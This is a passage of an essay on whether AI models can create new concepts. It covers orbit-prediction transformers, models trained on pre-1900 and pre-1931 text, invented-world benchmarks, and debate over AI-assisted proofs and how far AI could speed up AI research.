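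Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton added the concept of a force that explained them and applied to much else. To test whether the transformer had a similar concept, the researchers gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of planets in our solar system and trained it to predict it at the rest. A model that already kept track of masses and distances should need very little help to do this, but the transformer did badly.

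The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law for all five samples, which shows that the test could be passed.

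Models trained on the board game Othello suggest a reason. When researchers asked one to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Training rewarded the model for predicting moves, and the model kept the information it needed to do that.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the orbit model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector. The model therefore had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate the distances it needed to find the law.

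Liu's team used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, added some noise in training to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the transformer could see. With 100 positions, its internal values encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account. With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough because of this approximation:

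next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago. The time step is 0.2, and the Sun's pull gives an acceleration of (−1, 0). The formula puts the planet next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Without the acceleration term, the formula would put the planet at (1.020, 0.199). A model given only the last two positions therefore has to compute the Sun's pull to predict the next position correctly.

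A believer can say this shows that a transformer can find Newton's force once someone removes an accidental obstacle. A sceptic can answer that the researchers chose to show the model two positions because they already knew Newton's law. They also had to know what to look for inside the network, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The model that saw 100 positions predicted better with its ellipses, which are less sensitive to noise, so training for accurate prediction favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force.

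That is a serious problem for the view that prediction alone will lead to deeper concepts. It is much weaker evidence about current methods, because neither team's orbit model could read, reason in writing or run an experiment. Both teams also trained their models only on orbits, so the idea of force had little else to explain, whereas Newton also had falling bodies and the tides.

### Models that know nothing after a certain year

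Training a model only on text written before a certain date avoids having to decide which passages discuss the withheld idea. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained the language model Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Nature*, describes his attempts to get the model to produce quantum theory and relativity.

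Hla described to the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. The model once generated the claim that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's proposal. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics books without making sense of the observations.

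Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger model, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on text from the web.

Researchers tested talkie on Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. The prompt contained a few example programs, and the model had 100 tries at each new problem. It solved far fewer than its twin, although models trained on older text improved slowly as they got larger. Its correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In its best solution, talkie saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This took some grasp of how to undo an operation, but people understood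 that long before 1930.

These failures are only weak evidence that transformers cannot create concepts. If transformers can create them, but a model this small would arrive at quantum theory in only one attempt out of 100, it would still fail 99 percent of the time. If transformers can never create concepts, it would fail 100 percent of the time, so a single failure barely helps distinguish between the two possibilities. Meta's Llama 3, now an old model, was trained on nearly 60 times as much text as talkie.

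#### How later knowledge gets in

A success would also be hard to interpret, because talkie can produce information that its training data was meant to exclude. It can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he signed. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it sometimes correctly answered questions from the 1950s.

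Some text from after the cut-off gets in because library records give it the wrong date. Old books also come in later editions, with introductions and footnotes by modern editors. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents whose wording looked too recent, but the filter missed some. If a filter let through only one token in a million, 260 billion tokens would still contain 260,000 from after the cut-off, enough to fill about two books.

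Even turning scanned pages into text can introduce modern facts. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately than older software but sometimes insert facts that aren't on them. The older software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from its output as from a human transcription, though simple corrections recovered much of the lost efficiency.

Training the model to hold a conversation exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 talk with it. After this process, an earlier version spoke in lists like those on modern websites. This change in style is harmless, but a modern grader might also give higher grades to answers that lean toward modern physics.

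### General relativity from what people knew in 1911

Hassabis described his Einstein Test for AGI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. To pass, a model that knew only what people knew up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time.

The choice of year matters a great deal because it determines which ideas the model can learn from its training data. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on someone inside a closed box. Mathematicians had also developed the tools for describing curved spaces. The model would still have to connect these ideas and work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime.

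The bending of starlight by the Sun would help to show whether a model had rediscovered general relativity. In a 1911 paper, Einstein calculated that light passing close to the Sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. With the finished theory, he got about 1.7, because the curvature of space doubles the effect. A model that had only learned the calculation from the earlier paper would repeat 0.83. If a model derived the larger figure and also accounted for the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, the result would be much harder to explain as copying, as long as no later text had leaked into its training data.

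Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not form the assumptions itself. Hla's prompts gave away part of the answer by including Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. Machina Mirabilis failed despite this help with the part that Zahavy thinks a language model cannot do, which suggests that the model was too weak to test his claim.

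By September 2026, according to 张, several teams had built models with early cut-off dates, but the results fell well short of a breakthrough like Einstein's. The attempts 张 describes used small models from independent researchers, so no one has yet given Hassabis's test a fair trial with a model as capable as the leading ones.

### Invented worlds

Researchers can also make up a rule, such as a law of an imaginary universe, so that a model can't have memorized it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) takes this approach in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), which examines whether AI systems with plenty of computing power can infer genuinely new rules or only simple variations on their training data.

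The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, apply the same principle to puzzles. The early versions show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer how the first grid in each pair turns into the second. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games instead.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. With these scores, it is no longer plausible that language models cannot work out the rules of such a game. The difference between the scores also shows how much the model's performance depends on keeping its earlier conclusions. Its weights did not change during the games, so the adapter let it build on a rule that it would otherwise have had to work out again.

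However, these games withhold rules more than concepts. Chollet designed the benchmarks to rely on basic knowledge that people acquire in early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. If stepping on a blue switch opened every blue door in a game, for example, a player would have to discover that rule but would already understand switches, doors and colours. Learning such a rule is closer to learning that a "dax" is anything small or red than to discovering angular momentum. Developers can also train models on similar games, which might teach them to explore well without teaching them any particular rule.

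Experimenters could set a harder test by inventing a universe whose laws keep some unfamiliar quantity constant, and including problems that are practically impossible to solve without it. Finding that quantity and using it throughout would be much stronger evidence that a model had created a concept than finding the right switch.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test needs a model strong enough to have a real chance of producing the withheld idea. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be far less capable than the ones proving theorems in 2026. Reinforcement learning might close some of the gap, because a computer can generate and grade nineteenth-century mathematics exercises without adding later ideas. The training would have to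 exclude modern models and modern human raters.

The experiment also needs a control model that has learned the missing idea. Researchers could train both models on the same old text and add a few textbooks on relativity to the control's training data. If the control couldn't use relativity either, the first model's failure would show only that both were weak. To check whether later text had leaked into the first model's training data, researchers could ask it about unrelated events after the cut-off. If it could name the winner of a 1920 election, they would have reason to doubt that it had worked out relativity independently.

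The prompts must not lead the model to the withheld concept. If the concept is angular momentum, researchers might set 100 mixed mechanics problems, ten of which would be simpler with it, without saying which ten or that they have anything in common. The model would have to identify the quantity, retain it and use it on new kinds of problems. It would also have to choose which of its ideas to report without guidance.

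A single success would not satisfy Benson-Tilsen, who now thinks it plausible that models will form some partial concepts of their own and says this doesn't much change his overall view. The test should therefore cover perhaps 50 ideas from several fields, and both sides should agree on the list and the pass mark beforehand. If a model found 20 of the ideas with no sign of leakage, his position would be very hard to defend. If a strong model found none while its twin used all 50 easily, people who believe models can create new concepts would have to explain why.

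Testing a model on unsolved problems is a cheaper alternative, because an idea that no one has had cannot appear in the training data. But there is then no otherwise identical model trained on the idea to compare it with, and experts have to judge whether its solution contains a new concept or a difficult combination of old ones.

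## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show about new concepts

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence so far on whether current methods can create concepts, because no model could have copied them. Some solutions only answer a question, while others include a construction nobody had made before, such as an unusual arrangement of points. A solution contains a new concept only if one of its ideas is useful for other problems.

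### Counterexamples before the autumn

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large n the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. AI disproved this in May 2026, as the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Some arrangements have far more unit distances than Erdős thought possible. The result answers his question, but gives mathematicians a new concept only if the method behind it works elsewhere.

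The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in a similar way. The conjecture was that if a system of polynomials can be reversed near every point, another system of polynomials reverses it everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample, and it doesn't change any existing definitions.

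METR counted results like these in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It looked at five standing lists of open problems, including the Millennium problems and a list of 100 kept by the mathematician Ben Green. AI had helped solve three problems from these lists in 2026: the Jacobian conjecture and two entries on Green's list, one of them only in part. Between 2019 and 2025, people solved just under two of Green's problems a year. The number of new combinatorics papers posted online roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. METR concluded that mathematical discovery had probably sped up, but called the evidence from the lists weak. Reports of security flaws in software had risen much more sharply, while the pace of algorithmic improvement had not clearly changed.

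METR's count is already out of date for mathematics, and it measured answers rather than concepts. Many discoverers stress that they gave the model only a generic prompt, but METR warns that human expertise may still have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the solution.

### Ten thousand agents and 372 results

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Its proof shows that the speed of a fluid pushed by an outside force can become infinite in a finite time. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarizes the company's account. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem, and the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached a proposed solution in 88 hours. Along the way, the agents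 proved a result about the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and OpenAI fed it back into the search. The system therefore built on its own discoveries, which Gwern's loop of paired concepts has not been shown to do.

How much of this came from people is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, questioned whether their private sessions with OpenAI's Codex software had informed the company's work. If they had, the crucial idea might have come from a person.

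On October 6, OpenAI released 372 more results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that most of them came from a single prompt. People chose the problems, but human guidance can't explain much of what was new in those proofs.

#### A new code for the Unique Games proof

The most important result for computer science was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a set of variables with constraints on pairs of them, in which each value of one variable fits exactly one value of the other. Suppose x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and we count in a circle, so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1. Setting x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2 satisfies all three. If the last constraint is instead x = z + 2, no choice of values satisfies more than two.

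A computer can easily find out whether some choice satisfies every constraint by picking a value for one variable and following the consequences. The conjecture holds that if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell a game where some choice satisfies 99 percent of the constraints from one where no choice satisfies more than 1 percent. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture iconic, partly because so much follows from it. For example, a known method divides the points of any network into two groups so that the number of links between the groups is at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

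Researchers usually prove such results by translating a problem they already know to be hard into the new one. In the translation, they encode each variable's value as a table of 0s and 1s, and they need a quick way to detect tables that don't encode any single value. The classic encoding is the long code. If a variable has three possible values, the table has an entry for each string of three binary digits: 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. To encode the value 2, they write down the second digit of every string, which gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

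The test picks a string at random, adds noise by flipping each digit with a small probability, say 1 percent, and compares the table's entries for the old and new strings. In a genuine table, each entry depends on only one digit, so the two entries differ 1 percent of the time. In a table for very long strings that records whether most of the digits are 1s, each entry depends a little on every digit, and the two entries differ about 6 percent of the time. The test can therefore detect a table that mixes many values together.

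The long code for a variable with 1,024 possible values is a table of 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, a number with 309 digits. A later encoding, the short code, keeps only a structured part of that table, and one version needs 2⁵⁶ entries for the same variable. Researchers had used these and other codes for years without proving the conjecture.

OpenAI's proof applies an old idea, the noise test, to a new code. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that the code was neither the long code nor the short code but "some crazy recursive construction". The long code comes from one rule that fits in a sentence, and the short code is a piece of the long code. In a recursive code, each version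 is made from smaller versions of itself.

This goes well beyond AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications. People wrote the checker that selected that method, but here the model had to decide for itself that a strange new code was worth building, with no score to guide it until the whole proof worked. The code also made possible a proof that nobody could produce with existing codes. It meets every condition for concept creation except reuse. Moshkovitz suspects there may be another proof using the "half space code", which she considers natural. If she is right, mathematicians may adopt that proof and forget OpenAI's code.

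The paper was hard to reuse. Moshkovitz called it impossible to read without AI help and had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble the code's basic properties from claims scattered through the text. The problem was partly presentation, since Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, asked Claude for a better-written version and got one, according to Gasarch (2026) in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*.

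#### A faster way to multiply matrices

Another result from the same release bears on whether AI only tunes known methods. The researchers who used AlphaEvolve to lower the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371177 thought that a much larger advance would probably require new mathematical ideas. The OpenAI result lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop of about 0.121, which is roughly 50 times the total improvement between 2010 and 2024. Aaronson describes the approach as completely different from earlier ones. By the researchers' standard, the model had new ideas, but the result doesn't show whether any of them is useful beyond matrix multiplication.

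Gasarch, who writes a blog with Fortnow, was less impressed in October. He accepted that AI was combining known ideas, didn't consider this a problem, and thought current language models probably couldn't come up with new ones. He didn't explain in his post how this fits with the code Moshkovitz described, and a definition of "combining known ideas" broad enough to include that code would also include most human inventions.

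### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In its simplest form, the hypothesis limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Adding up these frequencies predicts about 78,628 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498, a difference of 130, which is less than the square root of a million, 1,000. If the hypothesis is true, the difference never grows much faster than the square root.

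Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean. The organizations behind Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that their checks showed the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without exploiting a loophole in the software.

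#### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement about the work. Alpöge writes that he had Claude combine two very different ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was "already new and shocking", and then guided it to the right analogous situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

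His example starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. The method counts points by finding a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, and a zero repeated 20 times counts as 20. So if the polynomial has a zero repeated 20 times at every point, there can be at most 50 points. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the primes.

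The new proof replaces repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are standard operations for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves a similar purpose to one repetition of a zero. Claude proposed the chain's length, which is √X lifts to count the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make his fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and said there were tens of others like it.

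Theta lifts and repeated zeros are both old concepts, but using one in place of the other is a new idea, similar to a child extending multiplication to fractions. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks language models combine concepts without reshaping them in this way. The proof is evidence against his view, though not clear evidence, because Alpöge says that ideas from the simplified setting led both him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts. Claude's clearest individual contribution was making the idea work.

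#### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but denies that AI could have achieved it alone. He stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the process for months, with help from Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. He adds that, as far as he has heard, nobody has drawn general lessons about how to do mathematics from the proof, or introduced new techniques or concepts.

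He is right that Alpöge mattered, and Alpöge's own account supports this. The number theory blogger Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, thinks Alpöge may have proved more new theorems with AI than any other person, and attributes this to a mix of skill and access to better models and more computing power. But the guidance was briefer than "months" suggests. The timeline in Alpöge's statement covers 41 days, from October 6 to November 16. The October results also show that models can prove important theorems with far less help, so they don't always need a guide.

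Marcus's claim about concepts was premature, because he wrote two days after the announcement, when hardly anyone had had time to study the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what happened over the following week or so. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic worked with Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, making it 58 times shorter. Other mathematicians directed AI systems to write 265-page and 73-page explanations. The company Axiom extended the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though its proof still depends on three published theorems that the company has not formalized. Since other people could apply the method to a new problem within ten days, it is at least partly reusable.

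Alpöge's timeline also begins with a result from OpenAI's October release, on what he calls the Stepanov determinant. Its place in the timeline suggests that it supplied one of the ideas he and Claude combined. If so, an idea from OpenAI's model helped Anthropic's model solve a harder problem six weeks later.

#### Was it a new kind of mathematics?

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, used Claude to compare five proofs written in Lean. His *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* divides mathematics into 35 fields and measures how widely each proof ranges across them. The Riemann proof ranges as widely as a proof divided equally among 12 fields, more than any of the others, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also has the highest share of links between fields: in 29 percent of the cases where one step uses another, the two steps belong to different fields. The measurements are rough because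 the software assigned steps to fields based on the names of files and results.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October he still did not expect further progress until around 2050. The atlas suggests that the proof came from new connections, and Zador writes that mathematicians have so far seen no new kind of mathematics in it. He compares Claude's approach to the brute force that IBM's Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

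The search was less mechanical than the comparison with Deep Blue suggests. A chess program tries the legal moves in each position, usually a few dozen, but a mathematician can introduce any definition at any step, so there is no list of moves to try. Claude needed some way of identifying chains of theta lifts as worth trying.

According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks the proof shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, because "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". Sceptics might like this view. A proof of 17 million lines probably does lack some ideas that would shorten it, but its length exaggerates this, since Alpöge expects most of it to prove unnecessary. A written version would take about 60,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had said it would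 take more than 250,000, but later admitted that he was joking.

### VP versus VNP, and a new algorithm

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that two classes of formulas, VP and VNP, are different. The problem is about two ways to combine the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids have many more terms, but subtraction lets most of the determinant's terms cancel, so a computer can find it quickly. The proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Anthropic proved that an n by n grid requires at least n^((ln n)^⅓) additions and multiplications, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. A quick method would use at most a fixed power of n operations, but this exponent grows with n.

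Aaronson's first impression, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is that both proofs seem to compress the formulas in a highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the nineteenth century to show that no list of infinite sequences is complete, by constructing a sequence that differs from the first one in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on. Any new concept is therefore likely to be in the compression. Both companies' proofs seem to use it, so more than one model was able to find it. It could still be more than recombination, since Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. Aaronson doesn't name a mathematician behind either proof.

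On the same day, three computer scientists published the first linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees that doesn't rely on random choices. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then checked and simplified the proof. This is unusually clear testimony about who had the ideas, from people who had an incentive to claim more of the credit.

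### Proofs that nobody understands

Many mathematicians think the results matter less than they appear to, because nobody has learned much from them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has long promoted Lean, said after the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that made it true, so a proof was also a sign of understanding. A Lean file can now establish a theorem without anyone understanding why it is true. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that mathematicians give academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as they have for new proofs.

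Tao thinks the remedy is what he calls digestion. In his lecture *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, he asks mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about explaining it, checking it and giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers the last step the most valuable. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results that appeared on November 20 by how digested they were. The proof about the Euler equations was readable, and the Riemann proof came last.

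Two months earlier, a few days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) also warned that a solution generated mostly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. People who use the equations in practice already had what they needed, so much of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it.

These are good reasons to want better explanations, but they don't settle whether a model created a concept. A child can have a concept of a chair without being able to explain it. The test is whether the idea is useful in further reasoning, and computers can help researchers check this. Lean code contains definitions as well as theorems, so researchers could look for new definitions that many later steps rely on, or that recur in unrelated proofs. A definition that shortened hundreds of arguments, rather than being used only once, would be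 a concept even if no human had yet understood it.

The lack of understanding makes it harder to rule out one sceptical reading, that each proof consists of thousands of small, familiar steps with no single idea connecting them. A system could find such a proof without creating any concept. Moshkovitz's description of the new code and Alpöge's description of the theta lifts are evidence against this reading, but both are early impressions of very long proofs.

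### The tests from 2023

The discussion of Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post produced two tests that don't depend on anyone's reaction to a particular theorem. The first is whether an AI system creates a new concept that people widely adopt. The second is whether AI creates concepts as good as those of human mathematicians, and about as often.

The 2026 proofs have not met the first test, because none of their concepts is in general use. The closest examples of adoption are Axiom's extension of the Riemann method and Alpöge's apparent use of an October result. But it is too early to count this as a failure. At the beginning of December, the code in the Unique Games proof had been public for two months and the Riemann proof for two weeks. Perfectoid spaces, one of the most successful recent concepts in number theory, took a few years to spread after Peter Scholze introduced them in 2011.

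Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, makes the same point about a different demand. A colleague had told him that AI isn't creative because it has never posed a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replied that AI cannot meet this standard "almost by definition", because a question takes years to become famous and the best models have done independent research for less than a year. He also accused the colleague of moving the goalposts. That charge is fair against anyone who once named the Riemann hypothesis as the test. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that people had named it more often than any other problem. The charge doesn't apply to the tests from 2023, which were about concepts from the start.

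The second test is at most half met. AI now answers hard questions faster than people do. OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October, while people had been solving Green's problems at a rate of two a year. But nobody has counted the new concepts in those results, and there may be none. If one in 100 of the results contained an idea as useful as those in good human papers, the release would contain about four, which would compare well with most mathematics departments. Experts can begin to estimate the number by reading a random sample of the proofs, without waiting to see whether other mathematicians use the ideas.

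Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for deflating hype, made a bet in March 2025 that comes close to the second test. He bet Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He gave three-to-one odds, which make sense only for someone at least 75 percent sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as saying he now expects to lose.

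Litt still distinguishes writing an excellent paper from inventing a new concept. He asks whether a language model could "invent the notion of a scheme, or of a perfectoid space", and thinks it is unclear how well models can discover analogies or do the other non-rigorous parts of research. Schemes, which Alexander Grothendieck developed around 1960, let mathematicians study whole numbers with the tools of geometry, and much of modern number theory depends on them. None of the 2026 results is known to contain a comparable concept. But Litt asks whether he or his readers could have invented schemes, and doubts that any part of mathematical research is beyond models in principle.

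Benson-Tilsen could apply his missing update here and conclude that the Riemann hypothesis needed less concept creation than people had believed. Zador's atlas gives that conclusion some support. The Unique Games code would be harder for him to explain this way, because an expert who had spent years on the problem saw a construction in it that was new to her. His prediction that models wouldn't produce many concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians could still prove right. That depends on how many such constructions there are and whether anyone finds a second use for them.

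## Whether AI can reach great power without creating concepts

Even if the proofs of 2026 turn out to contain few new concepts, AI could become powerful soon by speeding up the research that produces such concepts. People might find the missing ideas sooner with AI's help, or today's models might help build a later system that finds them. In 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked Demski whether he thought AI was becoming creative or thought it didn't need to be. Demski was relying on both claims.

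### From automated coding to new methods

Demski's case that AI doesn't need to be creative has four steps:

1. AI companies automate more and more of the programming and experimental work that their researchers do.
2. The researchers have more time to think creatively.
3. They can test each idea sooner, and they learn faster which abilities their models still lack.
4. The next big change in training methods, comparable to learning from human ratings or from verifiable rewards, therefore comes sooner, and the one after that sooner still.

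In this argument, the models only need the abilities that speed up AI research, and they never have to create a concept. *AI 2027* persuaded Demski that AI could overcome its other weaknesses later.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports the argument by claiming that AI's recent history contains only a few "eureka!" moments, such as the transformer, and that they come years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Anthropic concludes that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never became good at choosing what to research. The company admits that progress could stall until someone thinks of a replacement for the transformer, but considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure is still improving.

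### Ideas that spare time may not produce

Benson-Tilsen agrees AI can speed up the search for AGI, but he doubts it will do much more than double the pace. He doesn't think researchers with ten times the spare time will have ten times as many of the ideas that AGI needs. Most people never have such an idea, a lucky few have one, and a great genius may have several. He thinks these ideas usually require deep knowledge of a problem and a long struggle with it.

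He also thinks companies such as OpenAI are mostly working on something else, and asks, "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" He gave their current work less than a 4 percent chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

The point about long struggle looks weaker after 2026. The roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours did about 880,000 agent-hours of work. If an agent does as much in an hour as a person does, that is about 440 years of one person's full-time work in less than four days. But the agents had a precise question and could recognize a proof when they found one, and someone looking for a missing idea about intelligence may have neither advantage.

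Benson-Tilsen's point about working on the wrong thing is harder to answer. Anthropic may be right that most progress on current models is incremental and that AI can therefore speed it up, but a long series of such improvements wouldn't necessarily lead to AGI as Benson-Tilsen defines it.

### How one slow stage limits the rest

Benson-Tilsen illustrates the limits of automation with a process whose three stages take 50, 25 and 25 percent of the time. In a 100-day research project, these might be 50 days of programming, 25 of running experiments and 25 of deciding what to try. If AI cuts the programming to one day, the project takes 51 days, so research goes nearly twice as fast. Making the programming ten times faster again only shortens the project to 50.1 days, and no further speedup in programming can bring it below 50, because the other two stages take that long.

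The result is very different if AI also speeds up the other stages:

| Programming (days) | Experiments (days) | Deciding what to try (days) | Total (days) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 51 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 50.1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 27 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 33.3 |

Automating two of the three stages almost completely makes research less than four times as fast, but automating the third as well makes it 33 times as fast. A modest speedup today is weak evidence against a very large one later, because one slow stage can keep the overall speedup small even if AI has improved a lot at the others.

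People on both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much time the slow stage takes. Anthropic suggests choosing directions may be a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow a more than tenfold speedup. Benson-Tilsen expects the wait for rare ideas to take most of the time. If AGI is 30 years away and 28 of those years will be spent waiting for someone to have the right idea, automating everything else saves at most two years.

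OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may become one too. If an experiment occupies all of a company's chips for a week, having an agent write the code faster doesn't shorten the run. Without more or faster chips, the company can save time only by making its experiments more efficient or running fewer.

### What agents do at AI companies

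On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

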